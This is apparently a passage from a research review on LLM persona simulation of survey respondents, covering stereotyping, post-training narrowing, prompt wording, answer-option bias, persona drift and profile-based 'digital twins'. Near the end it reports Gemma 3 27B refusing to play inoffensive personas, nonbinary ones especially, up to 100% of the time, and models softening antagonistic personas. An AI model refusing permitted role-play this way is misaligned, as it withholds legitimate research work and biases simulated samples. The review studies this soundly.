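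Who wrote the training text may matter as much as its politics. A phrase such as "the Asian person" is more likely to come from text about a group than from text by its members, according to *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024), the full version of Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson's paper on outsiders' portrayals. That could explain why models often answer as outsiders imagine a member would. The researchers suspect that this happens most to groups that outsiders discuss more than members do, such as nonbinary people and people with impaired vision. The resemblance between models' answers and outsiders' imitations has been measured, but the idea that it comes from who wrote the training text is conjecture. One test would be to train a model mainly on text by a group's own members and see whether its portrayals of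 the group improve.

### Guesses about users

*The Personalization Mirage* shows that current models still use stereotypes to fill gaps in what they know about a person. It gave twelve models three facts about a user and six tasks, such as describing the user's home or choosing a birthday present. A judge model sorted every claim about the user into one of four types: stated in the facts, reasonable to infer from them, based on a stereotype, or fabricated. The table shows the last two types, which count as unsupported, as percentages of all claims.

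| Personas | Stereotypes | Fabrications | All unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | 12.7% | 32.1% | 44.8% |
| Neutral | 12.0% | 31.8% | 43.9% |
| Counter-stereotypical | 7.6% | 29.4% | 37.0% |

Stereotypes make up about a quarter of the unsupported claims but account for 5.1 points of the 7.8-point difference between the top and bottom rows. The neutral personas scored almost the same as the stereotypical ones, so facts that match a stereotype seem to increase guessing very little.

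The toy model would predict the lower rate of stereotypes for counter-stereotypical personas. One such persona is a kindergarten teacher who knits and deadlifts 500 pounds. If the first two facts together weigh 3 to 1 for a guess about the teacher and the third weighs 3 to 1 against it, the odds are even and the facts don't favor the guess. Stereotypes were also more common when the facts were less useful for the task, making up 19.8% of the claims about users' homes but only 4.5% of those in dating profiles.

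The study tested recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the problem isn't limited to older systems. The researchers chose the personas, so the study is a kind of intervention on the prompt, but the three sets of personas describe different people and may differ in other ways too. One proposed explanation is that models default to group statistics from their training text, which is plausible but untested.

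When the researchers asked for a list of what could be inferred from the facts, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. These percentages aren't directly comparable to rates of unsupported claims, since an unsupported claim may still be correct. Still, the models seem to be more careful when listing what follows from the facts than when writing something that needs more facts than they have.

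### The same models before and after post-training

Comparing a chat model with its base version can show what post-training adds. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for three pairs of open models. The models answered 59 Pew questions about economics in free text as members of six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, people with high incomes and Protestants. A judge model then matched each answer to one of the survey options.

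The first two columns of figures show the opinion distance from real respondents, averaged over the six groups and the whole population. For the last two, the researchers measured the difference between the answers of each pair of groups and divided it by the real difference, so 1 would be a perfect match.

| Model | Opinion distance, base | Opinion distance, post-trained | Group differences, base | Group differences, post-trained |
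|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.66 | 2.01 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.69 | 2.24 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.70 | 2.06 |

The base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models doubled them. The base models also reproduced more accurately which groups were close together and which were far apart, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the post-trained models.

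This result is hard to explain by training text alone, because one-sided text should make the base models exaggerate group differences too. They may do so, but noise could hide it. Base models often drift off topic, and if half of a base model's answers ignored the persona, differences exaggerated by 40% would appear at only 70% of their true size. Still, the simplest reading is that most of the exaggeration on these questions appears during post-training.

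Ignorance about the groups isn't a good explanation either. When the researchers asked for the percentage of a group that would choose each option, the post-trained models did better than the base models, although the 7B pair was nearly tied. Claude Opus 4.6, which they tested only on this task, had an opinion distance of 0.267, compared with 0.582 for assuming that every option was equally popular. A chat model can thus estimate fairly well how a group divides but fail to reproduce that division when it answers as one member at a time.

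This comparison is the best available evidence that post-training exaggerates groups, because each pair of models started from the same base. But the models were also prompted differently, with the base models continuing an interview transcript and the post-trained models following an instruction to simulate a participant. The post-trained models also ran at a temperature of 1.5, which should have made their answers more varied and so probably made them look better. Economic questions also divide the parties more than most questions do. Companies don't release the base versions of their frontier models, so outsiders can't check whether the pattern holds in those models.

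### Why training on preferences narrows answers

Preference training can turn a modest majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model. In the usual form of RLHF, a reward model gives each answer a score r, and the scores are meant to satisfy

share of raters who prefer A to B = e^(r_A) ÷ (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

If 60% prefer A, its score is higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. The language model then trains to earn high scores, while a penalty of strength β keeps it close to where it started. The exact solution to this problem is

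odds of A after training = odds before × (0.6 ÷ 0.4)^(1 ÷ β)

With β = 0.1, the odds of A over B go up by a factor of about 58. A model that started out giving A and B equally often would end up giving A 98% of the time. It would match the raters' 60% only with β = 1. Real training usually stops short of the exact solution, but *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites earlier work in which a single reward made the majority's preferences almost completely dominant.

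Raters' tastes may narrow the answers further. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) hypothesises that preference data has a typicality bias, because raters favour text that sounds familiar, and that models trained with DPO inherit it. Such a bias would put an unusual member of a group at a disadvantage even if nobody objected to the person's views.

Karouzos and colleagues measured how varied Olmo 3 7B's answers were on 15 tasks after each stage of its training. The developers made several versions from the same base model. The Think version learned from step-by-step reasoning written by two other models, and the Instruct version went on to learn from a broader mix of sources. The RL-Zero versions skipped supervised fine-tuning and DPO and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The figures are changes in semantic diversity, as percentages of the base model's.

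| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Preference training explains only part of the loss of diversity. Imitating the answers of two teacher models removed far more diversity than preference training with DPO did in either version, and reinforcement learning without the earlier stages removed little. The Think model lost 78% of its diversity on PRISM, a set of conversations about contested topics. PRISM is probably the task closest to simulating opinions, although it involved no personas.

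Varied wording can hide the narrowing. When the Think model wrote stories, its score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A researcher who skimmed fifty simulated interviews from such a model might notice the different phrasings and miss that the interviews all made the same point.

Losing some variety in post-training is harmless, because base models also produce more wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the diversity loss remained on one test of following instructions, compared with 38% on a programming test. Opinions have no correct answers, so this check wouldn't work for a simulated public.

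Every version came from the same base model, so we can be confident that post-training caused the narrowing. The evidence that the particular training data mattered is only correlational, because Think and Instruct differed in several ways and Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model. Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first, but this didn't restore the variety, so the narrowing seems to be in the models' weights rather than in the format of their answers. The character training in *The Chameleon's Limit* mostly narrowed simulated populations further, which suggests that practice at playing roles isn't enough to fix the problem.

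Less varied answers could be enough to exaggerate the differences between groups. If 60% of one group and 40% of another would answer yes to a yes-or-no question, a base model that shrinks the difference to 70% of its real size would give 57% and 43%. If post-training then raised each group's odds to the third power, the figures would be 70% and 30%, which is twice the real difference. Post-training could do this by strengthening the model's existing leanings, without teaching it any new stereotypes. Grief-Albert and colleagues mention a general loss of variety as a simpler alternative to their own explanation, and no one has yet distinguished between the two.

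### Weaker adaptation to context

Instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests and good responses, can make it worse at adapting to a particular person. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model received a task description and some examples, such as one respondent's answers to earlier survey questions, and had to predict the next answer. The tuned models were significantly less accurate than the base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in seven. Two of the seven involved predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what the tuned models had been trained for.

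Sorensen and colleagues ran the same experiment on ordinary tests of ability, where the tuned models did better in 8 of 24 comparisons and worse in 2. These models could still use examples when a question had one right answer, so the problem seems specific to tasks where the answer depends on the person.

Accuracy alone understates the damage done by tuning. For individual respondents to the World Values Survey, Gemma's accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4%. But its loss, which is higher when the model gives the real answer a lower probability, rose from 1.50 to 4.10, roughly equivalent to giving the real answer a 22% chance before tuning and less than 2% after. The tuned model's best guess was right nearly as often, but the model was far too confident in it. Qwen changed in much the same way and Llama much less. On international opinion questions, the gap between the models' answer distributions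 and people's roughly tripled in Gemma and Qwen and grew by half in Llama. Estimates of a simulated group's opinions based on next-token probabilities would reflect this overconfidence.

These results need not conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that models trained with RLHF or DPO were better at expressing a requested stance, because the tasks differ. A stance in the prompt works like an instruction, and post-training teaches models to follow instructions. Sorensen's models had to infer a person's outlook from examples and allow for several possibilities. Most survey personas resemble the second task, because the model must infer nearly all of the person's opinions. Liu and colleagues also tested no base models, so their scores can't show what post-training as a whole changed.

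The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that instruction tuning weakens adaptation, at least in these three model families. Why it does so is conjecture. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning creates expectations too strong for examples to override, overtrains models on tasks with a single right answer, or overfits them to particular benchmarks. They propose a different kind of retraining as a remedy.

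### Reward models and demographic prompts

Preference training could also weaken personas if the reward model gives an answer about the same score regardless of who is supposed to be speaking. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models, mostly with data gathered in 2024. Each model scored the possible answers to 493 OpinionQA questions, and the scores were converted into a distribution to compare with the answers of real groups.

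Elle then added demographic descriptions of 180 groups to the prompts, either as a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or an earlier survey question with its answer. The effects were small (effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.15), and most of the reward models matched the target group better without any description. On a separate test that offered stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, the descriptions made two reward models more likely to favour the stereotype and one less likely.

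If a reward model scores answers without regard to the persona, training pushes every persona towards the same answer. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy, and training multiplies the odds of support by ten for both. Simulated support becomes 94% and 87%, so the difference shrinks from 20 points to 7. This could help explain why some differences between groups disappear, but it is a poor explanation for the doubled differences in Grief-Albert and colleagues' models.

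The reward models' own opinions were closest to those of people from the American South with less formal education, but the default answers of the two small language models in Taday Morocho and colleagues' test best matched those of educated people. These results are compatible because the studies used different models and questions, but they are a reason not to assume that a language model will end up with the same opinions as its reward model. Elle prompted the reward models but didn't use them to train language models, so their effect on simulated respondents is conjecture.

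### The assistant behind the persona

Post-training also gives a model a default character, the helpful assistant, which a base model lacks. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a chat model asked to answer as a Republican produces an assistant's impression of a Republican. If so, the same character would be answering for every group, which could make the answers more uniform.

Some evidence for this idea comes from inside the models. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions in which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or dramatic characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The default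 assistant was almost at the consultant end. Lu and colleagues call the direction from the average role to the default assistant the Assistant Axis.

The researchers then changed the models' activations while the models were answering. When Qwen 3 32B was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. When the researchers shifted its activations away from the assistant end of the axis, it said it was born in São Paulo. So the axis affects how fully a model takes on a role. Larger shifts made the models' writing mystical or theatrical, which limits how far anyone could shift the activations of a model simulating a respondent.

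Part of the assistant axis appears to come from the original training text. When Lu and colleagues shifted two base models towards the assistant end, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants and less often mentioned a religious purpose. Post-training seems to build the assistant out of helpful human characters that the base model could already imitate. If some of the assistant's character remains when the model plays a persona, very religious people might be among those it portrays badly, but nobody has tested this.

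Interventions provide fairly strong evidence that the axis controls role-playing. Its link to misrepresented subgroups is conjecture, because the roles were mostly occupations and character types, and the tests didn't compare simulated parties, races or income groups with survey data. The explanation also conflicts with *Emulate or Estimate?*, in which post-trained models made groups twice as different as they really are. In Gemma, "calm" and "moderate" were among the traits closest to the default assistant and "zealous" was among the furthest away, so an assistant that showed through every persona should make partisans sound milder and more alike. A general increase in certainty would explain both the uniformity within groups and the exaggerated differences between them.

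To help decide between the two explanations, researchers could shift a chat model slightly away from the assistant end while it answers a survey as Democrats and as Republicans. If the assistant character is responsible, the answers within each party should become more varied and the gap between the parties should move closer to the real one. If the model is simply too certain, the shift should have little effect on either the variety or the gap.

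## Causes in the wording of personas and questions

A model can give different answers to two prompts that describe the same person. For example, a prompt could describe a respondent with "You are a Hispanic woman" or "You are a person named Ms. Garcia", and the choice affects how stereotyped the answers are.

### Instructions, interviews and surnames

In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 simulation papers and found that most gave the model a direct instruction and an explicit demographic label. They then compared three ways of assigning the role: a direct instruction ("You are..."), the third person ("Think of..."), and an interview in which the persona has already answered questions about itself. They combined each with three ways of conveying race and gender: an explicit label ("a Hispanic woman"), a label with its category ("a person of gender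 'female'"), and a title with a surname ("Ms. Garcia").

Lutz and colleagues had five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters write self-descriptions and social media bios for 15 groups. Each group combined one of five racial or ethnic categories (white, Black, Asian, Hispanic and Middle Eastern) with one of three genders (male, female and nonbinary). The researchers counted "marked words", which appear significantly more often in a group's texts than in those of a reference group (white people for race, men for gender). Typical marked words were "resilience" for Black personas and "heritage" for Asian ones. A high count means that the texts emphasize what sets the group apart, though not every marked word is a stereotype.

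The table shows how the number of marked words changed, according to a regression that held the group and the task constant.

| Model | Surname instead of explicit label | Interview instead of direct instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −14.2 | −11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6.2 | −6.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | −5.6 | −3.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −4.5 | −3.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −18.9 | −15.3 |

The regression predicts about 32 marked words in Llama 3.3 70B's self-descriptions of Hispanic men when the prompt uses a direct instruction and an explicit label, and about 18 when it uses a surname instead of the label. Wording the prompt in the third person made little difference. Surnames also made the texts more varied in every model, and the interview format did so in three of the five. Nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas got the most stereotyped texts overall. With a direct instruction and an explicit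 label, 72% of OLMo 2 32B's self-descriptions for Hispanic personas weren't in English, although the prompts were. Nearly all of them were in English when the prompt used a surname or the interview format.

The survey answers changed much less. Eight of the groups answered 100 OpinionQA questions. These are the average opinion distances for OLMo 2 7B, the most accurate model. Random answers had a distance of 0.25.

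| | Direct | Third person | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Explicit label | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Label with category | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The interview format lowered opinion distance significantly in four of the five models, but in OLMo 2 7B it helped only when the prompt named the race and gender. The interviews that named them also listed the alternatives, by asking whether the persona was white, Black, Asian or Hispanic, while the interviews with surnames asked only for a name. So part of the benefit may come from the list rather than the interview format. Lutz and colleagues didn't test the two separately.

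Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B mostly did worse than random answers, even though Llama was good at picking each group's most common answer. In 88% of cases, Llama gave a single option a probability above 0.999. In the earlier example about military spending, always giving the most common answer produced an opinion distance of 1.0, while picking options at random would produce only 0.5. A large model can therefore identify a group's most common answer and still score worse than random guessing on this measure, and better wording of the persona does little to change that.

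### What a surname adds

Surnames carry information that the researcher didn't intend. One model described a "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", who was supposed to be a Black American, as a history enthusiast from Paris. Of the ten surnames that stood for Black Americans, eight are Haitian or West African, such as Pierrelouis and Diallo. Most Black Americans have surnames like Williams or Johnson, which many white Americans share, so a surname distinctive enough to signal race tends to suggest an immigrant family as well. The surnames of the Asian personas also suggest specific backgrounds, such as Vietnamese for Nguyen and Indian for Patel.

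Surnames might also reduce stereotyping because race affects the model's output less when the prompt only implies it. That is an improvement in a self-description, where race needn't come up. In a survey, however, the groups' answers are supposed to differ, and surnames did not bring the model's answers closer to those of real people. A researcher who switches to surnames because the texts look less stereotyped could end up with simulated groups that differ less than the real ones do.

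### Option letters and option order

The question can distort the answers too. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, without a persona. They measured each model's preference for the letter A:

A-bias = P(model picks "A" when the options are in random order) − 1 ÷ number of options

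A model that responds only to the content of the options has an A-bias of zero, because each answer is equally likely to be labelled A. All the models had a substantial A-bias, and it persisted when the option labelled A wasn't listed first.

Asking each question with the options in every possible order and averaging the results corrects for this. Suppose a model picks A 70% of the time, whatever A stands for. It says yes 70% of the time when "yes" is A and 30% when "yes" is B, an average of 50%. Another model might say yes 80% of the time when "yes" is A and 50% when "yes" is B. Its average is 65%, so it does lean towards yes.

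After this correction removed the bias, the base models' answers were almost evenly spread over the options on every question. The instruction-tuned models' answers were less evenly spread but generally no closer to the census. GPT-4 did best, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

A model that spreads its answers evenly will appear to best represent the groups whose own answers are evenly spread. In the Pew polls, people aged 65 and over had the least evenly spread answers of any age group, and widowed people had the least evenly spread answers of any marital status. Both are among the groups that the 2023 OpinionQA study found models reflected poorly. That finding may be due more to how much people in these groups agree with each other than to what the models learned about them.

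In Lutz and colleagues' results, opinion distance was lowest for Black personas and highest for white ones, but the two small models tested on the World Values Survey matched individual Black respondents less often than white ones. Both results would follow if Black respondents' answers varied more, because a hedged distribution fits varied answers better than a single guess does. But Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma showed the same pattern, and Llama's answers were not at all hedged, so greater variation can't be the full explanation.

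These models are old, and a persona gives a model more than the option letters to base its answer on. Still, the problem is easy to check for. In Llama 2 7B, changing the order of the options shifted the answers about ten times as much as typing errors in the question did, according to the results in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023). Lutz and colleagues kept the options in a fixed order to save computing time, so order effects may have influenced their opinion distances.

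### Probabilities that disagree with the written answer

Researchers who read a model's answer from its next-token probabilities assume that the next token will be an option letter, but a chat model may start with "Sure" instead. Suppose "Sure" has a probability of 98%, C has 1.5% and A has 0.5%. After rescaling the letters' probabilities to sum to 100%, the researcher records 75% for C and 25% for A, even if the full reply would have been "Sure, my answer is A".

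Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested whether the option letter that six chat models were most likely to output first matched their written answers. They used 414 OpinionQA questions with no persona and shuffled the options ten times. The two disagreed in up to 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the disagreement in most of them but didn't remove it. When the prompt template included a sample question with the answer "C", the 70B model's most likely first letter was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were more evenly spread.

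In five of the six models, the written answers also changed less when the options were shuffled. *Look at the Text* (2024) likewise found written answers more robust to changes in the question. Refusals may explain part of this consistency, because a model that refuses a question in every order counts as perfectly consistent on it. Llama 2 7B refused up to 51.4% of the questions.

The mismatch doesn't always occur. When Lutz and colleagues sampled 100 written answers per question from OLMo 2 7B, the distribution of those answers was only 0.034 away from the one based on probabilities. Researchers can run this check on a few questions before relying on probabilities. However, the check only covers multiple choice, and Liu and colleagues' comparison suggests that free-text answers can favour a different side from multiple-choice ones.

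### How little demographics explain in people

Even a perfectly worded persona is limited by how much its attributes reveal about a person. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured this in ten datasets of people's ratings of texts, for example for toxicity, politeness or irony. In their regressions, the known attributes of the raters, mostly demographics and in some cases attitudes or habits, explained at most 10.6% of the variation in the ratings, and less than 5% in seven of the ten datasets. A similar set of attributes explained 71.9% of the variation in the 2012 presidential vote, which the early simulations reproduced well.

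These percentages also tell us how varied a faithful simulation should be. If a persona's attributes explain a share R² of the variance, then

spread among people who fit the persona ÷ spread in the whole population = √(1 − R²)

If a persona explains 10% of the variance in answers (an R² of 10%), people who fit it still differ from each other 95% as much as people in general do, measured by standard deviation. With an R² of 72%, they differ about half as much. So on most questions, a simulator asked repeatedly with the same persona should give widely varying answers. If it gives one confident answer, it is overstating how well the persona predicts what people say.

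Hu and Collier then had models answer 21 election-survey questions as each of 600 respondents. The models' answers explained more of the variation in people's answers on questions where a regression on the respondents' attributes also explained more. One of the best models, a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 2, explained 81% as much variation as the regression. But where the regression explained less than 10% of the variation, the models often explained none. On the text ratings, adding the persona helped only modestly on average, and GPT-4, the strongest model, did slightly worse with it on three of four datasets.

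The regressions were linear and ignored interactions between attributes, so demographics may explain somewhat more than this. Some of the unexplained variation also comes from careless answers rather than real disagreement. Still, a persona made of six demographic facts lacks the information needed to simulate an individual.

Hu and Collier found that the models' accuracy stayed about the same when they paraphrased the attributes or changed their order. In Lutz and colleagues' results, rephrasing the prompts also mattered less than using surnames or the interview format. Small changes of wording therefore seem fairly safe, at least for accuracy, but changing how the prompt presents the person is riskier.

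### Whether a result survives a change of prompt

In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) tested how much persona results depend on the setup. They had five small Llama and Qwen models answer about 5,000 multiple-choice questions as 41 personas, including "a Republican", "a disabled person" and "a biologist". They tested each persona in all 48 combinations of four persona formats, four question formats and three temperatures.

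A persona's accuracy differed between two settings by an average of 1.0 to 6.6 points, depending on the model. The question format caused the most instability, and temperature generally caused the least. Formats that asked for an explanation were the least stable. The type of persona had little effect on instability, but the best and worst personas differed between a setup chosen for stability and one chosen for instability.

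Another of their measures is less alarming than it sounds, because even rare errors lower it sharply. Of the questions that a persona got right in at least one setting, the most stable model got only 47% right in all 48. A model with a 1.5% chance of error each time would get only 48% right in all 48. The changed rankings are more worrying for anyone comparing groups. The questions had correct answers, however, so the results show how unstable persona prompts can be but don't measure the instability of simulated opinions.

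Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, looked at opinions, decisions and social judgements. They varied 57 attributes one at a time in seven families of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each question had two options, and the effect of an attribute was

effect = ln(odds of A with one value) − ln(odds of A with another value)

If a risk-tolerant persona picks A 80% of the time and a cautious one picks it 50%, their odds of picking A are 4 and 1, so the effect is ln(4/1), or about 1.39.

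The researchers used 181 questions to estimate how training had changed these effects, then used those estimates to predict the effects on 45 new questions. In six of the seven families, a separate multiplier for each attribute and type of task predicted better than a single multiplier for everything, though only two of the improvements held up under the strictest test. This suggests some regularity, but much of it was lost when the researchers reworded the prompt. Multipliers re-estimated from the new wording predicted better than the old ones in all six families tested. Changing only the examples in the prompt, or only the persona's country, often hurt the predictions less.

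The multipliers from the old and new wordings had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, but these fell to between 0.15 and 0.63 once Zhou and colleagues removed the average that the multipliers had in common. Training made persona effects stronger in general under both wordings, but which attributes it strengthened most depended much more on the wording.

Placing a trait inside a full profile mattered even more. In base models, the trait kept only 2% to 10% of the effect it had on its own. At 10%, the effect of 1.39 shrinks to 0.14, and the gap between 80% and 50% shrinks to one between about 53% and 50%. The experiment can't show whether the other traits changed the meaning of this one or the longer prompt just diluted it. Either way, the effect of "conservative" in a one-line persona is a poor guide to its effect in a two-page one.

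In a separate comparison with US survey data, the models got the direction of the difference between two groups right only 57% to 70% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Two halves of the human sample agreed on the direction 95% of the time. Zhou and colleagues corrected much of the models' overconfidence by adjusting their probabilities, but that adjustment can't put the groups in the right order.

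A persona's traits can also be clear in survey answers but barely show in other kinds of text. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) had five open models use the same personas in surveys, essays, social media posts and conversations. They scored consistency from 0 (always the same trait) to 1 (no better than random). Happy and sad personas scored between 0.00 and 0.26, and political ones between 0.36 and 0.70. Much of the political inconsistency came from answers that expressed no political view, especially to everyday questions such as what music the persona liked. Some of this inconsistency is realistic, since real conservatives don't bring politics into every answer either.

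### Losing the persona in a long conversation

A persona may fade during a simulated interview or user test, which can run for dozens of turns. A 2024 study of Llama 2 70B, described in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), found significant drift within eight rounds.

Newer models still drift from their personas. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations in which a student with ADHD told a friend about the school day. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B played the student. After every four turns, judge models who saw only those turns rated the student's symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54. Without any reminder, the average score fell from 27.5 after turn 4 to 7.6 after turn 28.

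Repeating the full persona at intervals slowed the later decline by 35% to 38%, and telling the model to remember its persona slowed it by 22% to 27%. In the best method, a monitoring model compared the student's recent behaviour with its early behaviour and wrote specific instructions. This slowed the decline by 87%, though the final score was only 18.9.

Real students might also show fewer symptoms as a conversation goes on, and there was no human group for comparison. But a fall of nearly three quarters is large, and a questionnaire might not reveal it. Earlier work cited by Leins and colleagues found that models can still describe their persona correctly when asked directly, even as their spontaneous behaviour drifts from it.

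The researchers left out personas with mild or no symptoms because earlier work found that these barely drifted. If the same is true of opinions, a persona close to the model's default would keep its views while an unusual one would gradually lose them. That would add to the other errors affecting unusual members of a group, but no one has measured this effect for demographic personas.

The assistant's own character also drifts, depending on the topic and the model, so drift isn't always a return to the assistant. Lu and colleagues found that Qwen 3 32B stayed close to its usual assistant character in conversations about coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. *ContextEcho* (2026) found drift in long coding sessions too, though the amount varied widely across 23 frontier models. A single reminder largely restored the intended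 manner.

Where the persona appears in the prompt may also matter. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines cases where the persona is no longer in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) but remains in the conversation itself. The model can then stop speaking as that person even though it still has the persona's details available.

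### Refusals and softened answers

There is little good evidence on personas with offensive views. The closest comes from Reusens and colleagues, whose models often drifted from antagonistic or careless behaviour towards something more likeable. The researchers attribute this to social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. If models soften hostile opinions in the same way, a simulated public will look more tolerant than the real one. But a model might handle a prejudiced opinion differently from a disagreeable personality.

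Models also refuse inoffensive personas. Lutz and colleagues counted how often a model declined to write a self-description or answered as an AI. This almost never happened in three of their models, but Gemma 3 27B did it up to 100% of the time for some combinations of prompt and group, particularly with nonbinary personas and the interview format. The interview format, which improved survey answers the most, therefore also made this model more likely to drop the role. Lutz and colleagues suspect that the personas conflicted with the model's instructions to act as an AI assistant, because the personas were in the user's message rather than the system prompt.

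They removed these responses before measuring stereotypes, which is reasonable when studying how models write but would bias the sample in a simulated survey. If 20 of 1,000 personas are nonbinary and the model refuses to play any of them, the survey will look complete, with a 98% response rate, but will include no nonbinary respondents.

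## Correcting the persona description

The easiest remedies change the prompt, not the model. A few demographic facts reveal little about a person's opinions, so the obvious change to try is a longer description.

### Five hundred answers per person

*Twin-2K-500* is a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans, each of whom answered over 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic choices. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave GPT-4.1 each person's complete answers, about 128,000 characters of text, and had it answer new questions as that person. They also invited the real people back. In 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation, 1,784 of them answered the same questions as their twins. The studies had 164 outcomes, and accuracy on each was

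accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| ÷ length of the scale

A twin that answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, when the person answered 5, scores 0.833.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

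The full profile was only 0.014 more accurate than no profile, and its 0.002 advantage over the demographic facts was not statistically significant. Higher accuracy was probably possible. When people in *Twin-2K-500* repeated some earlier tasks, they matched their own first answers with an accuracy of about 0.82, although those tasks were not the ones in the new studies.

The full profile helped more with the correlation, although a correlation of 0.2 is still weak. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also did. Peng and colleagues explain the difference with an example of two people who have the same demographics and answer 2 and 4. Twins given only the demographics might both answer 3, while twins given full profiles might answer 3 and 5. Each twin is still one point off, but the two are now in the right order. A full profile can therefore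 help rank people even if it doesn't help predict their answers.

The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and twins that vary too little can't stand in for a population, whatever the reason. On average, their answers differed from those of the demographics-only twins by 0.132 of the scale and from those of the real people by 0.252. Peng and colleagues treat the twins' being closer to the demographics-only twins as a sign of stereotyping. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because people's answers contain noise that no profile could predict, so two sets of best guesses will usually be closer to each other than to the real answers.

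Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall, probably because the profiles contain little information about the new questions. Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, on the full profiles and up to 650 people's real answers to each new question, and the correlation between its predictions and the real answers stayed below 0.29. The twins, which had seen none of those answers, did about as well as XGBoost trained on 180 people. Even with 500 answers per person, the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

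### Interviews and related answers

Results are much better when the profile covers the same topics as the questions. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also took surveys, including the General Social Survey, which they took again two weeks later. The current version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5, and the table shows how often its answers exactly matched the participants' on the survey's core questions.

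| Source of the answer | Same answer as the person |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, no model | 59.3% |
| Model given a short self-description | 59.7% |
| Model given demographics | 60.4% |
| Model given other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographics predicted people's answers barely better than giving everyone the most common answer. Interview and survey answers together closed nearly two thirds of the gap between demographics and the consistency of people's own answers. They also increased the spread of simulated opinions from 70% to 87% of the spread among real participants. The average correlation between pairs of questions fell from 0.36 to 0.21, still above the 0.12 found among real participants.

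Some groups benefited more than others. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst predicted education groups shrank from 6.9 points to 2.7, and the gap between ideologies from 7.9 to 5.2, about the size of the gap in people's own consistency. But interviews on their own widened the gap between races by 1.8 points. The richer profiles also didn't help predict choices in games played for real money.

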